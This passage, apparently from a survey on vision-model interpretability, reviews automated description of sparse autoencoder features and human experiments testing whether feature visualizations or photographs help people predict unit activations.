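### Describing units in words

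Sparse autoencoders can have thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand. Two methods from 2022 produce descriptions automatically. MILAN generates a phrase that is much more likely for the image regions that activate a unit most than for images in general. This makes it less likely to produce phrases like "an object" that fit almost anything. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list of candidates fits each image in a large set, and picks the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. Unlike network dissection, it needs no labelled pixels, but it can only use words on the list.

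MAIA (2024) is an automated agent built on a model that handles both images and text. It can retrieve the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, generate or edit images, record how the unit responds, and revise its description of the unit. In principle it can do what the curve detector researchers did by hand, such as removing the dog from a photograph and keeping the lawn. Its descriptions still depend on which experiments the agent runs.

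Yamauchi and colleagues map a MACO picture into CLIP's representation and select the closest written descriptions, such as "whisker spots" for a cat. The candidates are 130 phrases written by other models, which were given the predicted class and in some cases the photograph. The selected phrase is therefore likely to be plausible even if the picture contributes little, and the candidates may not include an unexpected reason for the prediction, such as the arm on a dumbbell.

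### Scoring a description by its predictions

If a description is right, someone who has only the description should be able to predict when the unit is active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turned this into a score for sparse features in vision models. They consider earlier methods such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect insufficient, because these either need concepts prepared in advance or give broad descriptions that aren't tied to a place in the image. Their procedure works as follows:

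1. Find the ten images that activate the feature most, divide each into a 4 by 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of the images, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
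4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues tried three kinds of autoencoder on three image networks and three datasets. The average correlation over features ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would mean perfect predictions, although every autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder can thus reproduce a layer's activations well from features that are hard to describe.

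As a control, they shuffled the captions within one configuration, and the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The language model's predictions therefore depended on the captions and not just on activations usually being low. In a small survey, the model's scores on 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

A feature may score low because it has no clear meaning, because the captions omit what matters, or because the language model predicts badly. The scores didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as sparsity, so none of those measures can safely replace a test of the descriptions.

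This procedure still relies on top activations, as earlier work in the field did. The explanation is based on five of the most strongly activating images, and half of the test images also come from that top group. A description that fits only the strongest responses can therefore do well, as "clock" might for a curve detector if the photographs that activate it most are mostly of clocks.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made the test images harder to tell apart. For each of 1,000 sparse features, they selected five pairs of images that the network represents similarly but that activate the feature very differently. A language model had to pick the image with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the language model's accuracy on DINOv3 features with different kinds of evidence.

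| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with edited reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The written description did worse than the strongest images in every setting, although the same language model had written it from such images. Putting the images into words loses some of the information in them, especially about fine differences between birds or cars.

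Adding images with low activations helped the most. Two features can respond most strongly to the same part of the same photographs even if, for example, one responds to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Such features can't be distinguished by their strongest images alone.

Gu and colleagues address this ambiguity by raising or lowering one feature in a photograph's patch tokens and using a trained decoder to turn the altered tokens back into an image, so that a viewer can compare the versions. This improved accuracy on birds and cars by one to two points but slightly lowered it on ImageNet. Because the decoder is an image generator trained on photographs, some of the changes in the picture may come from how it fills in detail.

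## 2020 to 2026: Whether the images help people predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures for one channel of Inception V1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Gu and colleagues later gave much the same test to a language model.

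### Choosing between two photographs

In the standard version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images with very high activations for a channel on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. Two photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picked the one that belonged with the high-activation images, rated their confidence, and then learned the answer. The reference images were either photographs or images computed with the 2017 Distill method, including its diversity term.

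Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 10 of them experts. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reference images | Accuracy with computed images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
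| One high, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

The computed images helped, since accuracy was close to chance without reference images. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On this simple model, participants in the first experiment knew the answer 64% of the time with computed images and 84% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

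Experts did not do significantly better than lay people, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier to predict than random ones. This partly answers the suspicion that published visualizations look helpful only because researchers selected them.

The comparison may favour photographs because the images to be judged were also photographs. A participant can match one lawn to another without knowing whether the channel responds to lawns. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. The computed images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When the team stopped the optimizer at a natural level of activation, the images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

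The team chose test photographs with extreme activations to measure the best performance possible. Out of 50,000 photographs, the correct answer was always among the 110 with the highest activation and the wrong one among the 20 with the lowest.

### Covering part of a photograph

If computed images isolate the cause of a response, as Olah and colleagues had argued, they should help people predict what happens when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on 18 units of Inception V1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of the image. They placed the square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy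 with the higher activation.

Of five groups of 50 people recruited online, four each saw a different type of reference image and one saw none. All the reference images produced high activations. Accuracy was 60% without references, 67% with computed images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and computed images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Only the difference between having references and having none was statistically significant.

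People could beat 50% without reference images because some squares obviously hide more than others. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is correct 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. The reference images therefore added little beyond such rules. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

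In this task, photographs no longer helped people more than feature visualizations did. One likely reason is that both choices came from the same photograph, so matching the subject or the background no longer helped. The change of participants is an unlikely explanation, because the team had repeated the 2020 comparison online and photographs had again helped more.

The result is evidence against a large causal advantage for computed images, but the margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small one. Each square also covered about a sixth of the picture, which is too much to test whether a unit's response depends on a dog's eye or its whole head. The task therefore could not show whether computed images help people make such fine distinctions.

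### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the choice between two photographs to compare networks. They thought larger networks might be easier to understand, since fewer features would have to share a unit. Their nine networks ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team tested 84 random units per network, with 30 people for each unit.

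When the reference images were photographs, people scored about 80% for every network. No network was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. The study was designed to detect differences of 10 points, so its results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a small one.

Photographs also helped people more than computed images did in all seven networks tested with both. One was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which had let Engstrom and colleagues produce recognizable images without a prior. Its computed images helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but far less than photographs did.

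Researchers had tuned the 2017 method to Inception V1, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that its settings did not suit other networks. For each unit, they searched for the largest diversity weight at which the computed images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They could not retune everything, so low scores for computed images from newer networks may partly reflect the method. They left out the two transformers because they found no method they could justify using on them.

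For two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method, they also made the task harder. They kept the reference images at the extremes of activation but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than almost all others do. At that level, people who saw computed images scored close to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top, so the units probably didn't respond to the harder photographs in a different way.

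This is practical evidence of the problem that Geirhos and colleagues had described in their theorems. Knowing what a unit does at its extremes did little to help people predict its response to other photographs, even ones that activated it fairly strongly.

### Measuring interpretability without people

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The 2023 team therefore published its data so that others could develop an automated measure. The team also tried two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's activation is within the image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither had a meaningful relationship with people's accuracy.

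Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the evaluation in 2024 by replacing human judgements with a measure of how similar pairs of images look. Its results correlated with people's answers. The measured differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which the three researchers linked to superposition. The measure makes testing whole networks possible, but its agreement with people's answers is only as informative as the task they were given.

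### Reference images that explain nothing

In the two-photograph task, participants can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. Some participants in 2020 said that when one photograph clearly belonged with the low-activation images, they chose the other by elimination.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut for two networks from the 2023 study. They kept the low-activation images but replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These replacements carry little or no information about the unit, so people who relied only on their understanding of it should have scored 50%.

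| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval for the line above | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Gain from informative images | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The original study ranked ResNet-50 above the transformer. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. ResNet-50's baseline of 60.0% leaves 40 points to gain, whereas the transformer's baseline of 53.6% leaves 46.4. Dividing each gain by the points available, as in the last line, makes the two networks practically equal. The control therefore shows that the old scores can't be used to rank these networks, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to interpret.

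It also weakens the comparison of the other seven networks, whose baselines nobody has measured. Most differences between networks were a few points, and the two known baselines differ by more than six. The comparison could have missed a large benefit from scale only if the larger networks had much lower baselines. The high accuracies of 2020, such as 92%, also overstate how well people understood the channels.

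The advantage of photographs is better supported. It appeared in comparisons within the same network, and it held in the versions of the second 2020 experiment that had no low-activation images. With a single reference image, for example, photographs won by 73% to 65%. Their lead was 19 points with nine high-activation and nine low-activation images, though part of that larger lead may come from participants being able to rule out wrong answers more easily.

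The shortcut can't explain the near-chance scores on harder photographs, because it would raise accuracy. It also doesn't apply to the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, since participants saw no low-activation references and the team measured a baseline without any references.

### Pointing and describing

To avoid the shortcut, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two other tasks. They tested features, rather than units, from sparse autoencoders, and chose the features that contributed most to each network's classification of 559 varied photographs. For each feature, participants saw an image computed with MACO, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heatmaps showing where it was active in them.

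In the pointing task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the heatmap for that photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the share below the heatmap's average, then

score = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If a feature is active in one small area, 80% of the pixels might lie below its average value. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, which the team calls chance. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and one on a pixel with a higher value than 40% scores 0.25. But random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, where m is the share of pixels below the average, which gives 0.35 in this example. Random clicks therefore score lower on concentrated features than on diffuse ones,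 so the scale is not fully comparable across features.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used CLIP to score how well each description fitted the most active parts of the nine photographs, and called this score plausibility. They used a language model to measure agreement, which is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

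The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six transformers were trained on ImageNet labels. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images to produce general-purpose representations. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. Pointing scores in the table are out of 100.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
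|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fair comparison for the four foundation models because it is about the same size, and it did better than all of them in both tasks. It also kept its lead in pointing when the team scored the clicks against heatmaps from another method, although the smaller ViT-S then fell behind CLIP and DINOv3. People were most confident with DINOv2, but it came last in pointing and agreement, so their sense of having understood a feature was a poor guide to whether they had.

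Six networks are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a network's interpretability is unrelated to its performance. The correlation between plausibility and performance at marking objects, for instance, was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with six data points.

Colin and colleagues did find a strong correlation between interpretability and how concentrated a feature's activation is (0.91 for pointing and 0.99 for plausibility). The 2023 team had found no such relationship among single units. Both results may be right, since Colin and colleagues compared averages of whole networks. But they calculated concentration with the same heatmap method they used to score the clicks, so the correlation with pointing may partly reflect that method.

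Participants always saw the computed image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the experiment compares networks but can't show whether the MACO images helped.

### Is prediction the right test?

These experiments are the kind of test that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Subjective ratings would have been a weak substitute. In 2020, people disagreed widely about how intuitive the computed images were and were neutral on average, and the DINOv2 results show that people's confidence can be misplaced.

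However, people can predict a unit's response correctly without understanding what causes it. Someone who mistakes a dog unit for a lawn unit will still be right about most photographs that show both a dog and a lawn. Covering part of an image tests for such mistakes directly, and in that task photographs helped people no more than computed images did.

A low score is also hard to interpret because it may come from a bad picture, a participant who overlooked something, or a unit with no simple meaning. The comparison between photographs and computed images avoids much of this difficulty because it uses the same units for both.

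Researchers use the images differently from the participants in these studies. Participants in the 2021 experiment took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, while Cammarata and colleagues spent months testing ideas they got from the pictures of curves. Borowski and colleagues caution that their task measures only one kind of usefulness. An image that rarely improves a quick prediction could still suggest a hypothesis that nobody would have formed from photographs.

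Computed images should help most when the photographs that activate a unit most strongly are misleading, but the main experiments sampled most of their units at random. For one curve detector, for example, many of those photographs showed clocks. An experiment could test this by showing participants either the photographs or the computed images for such units, then asking them to predict the response to a curve without a clock and to a square clock without curves.
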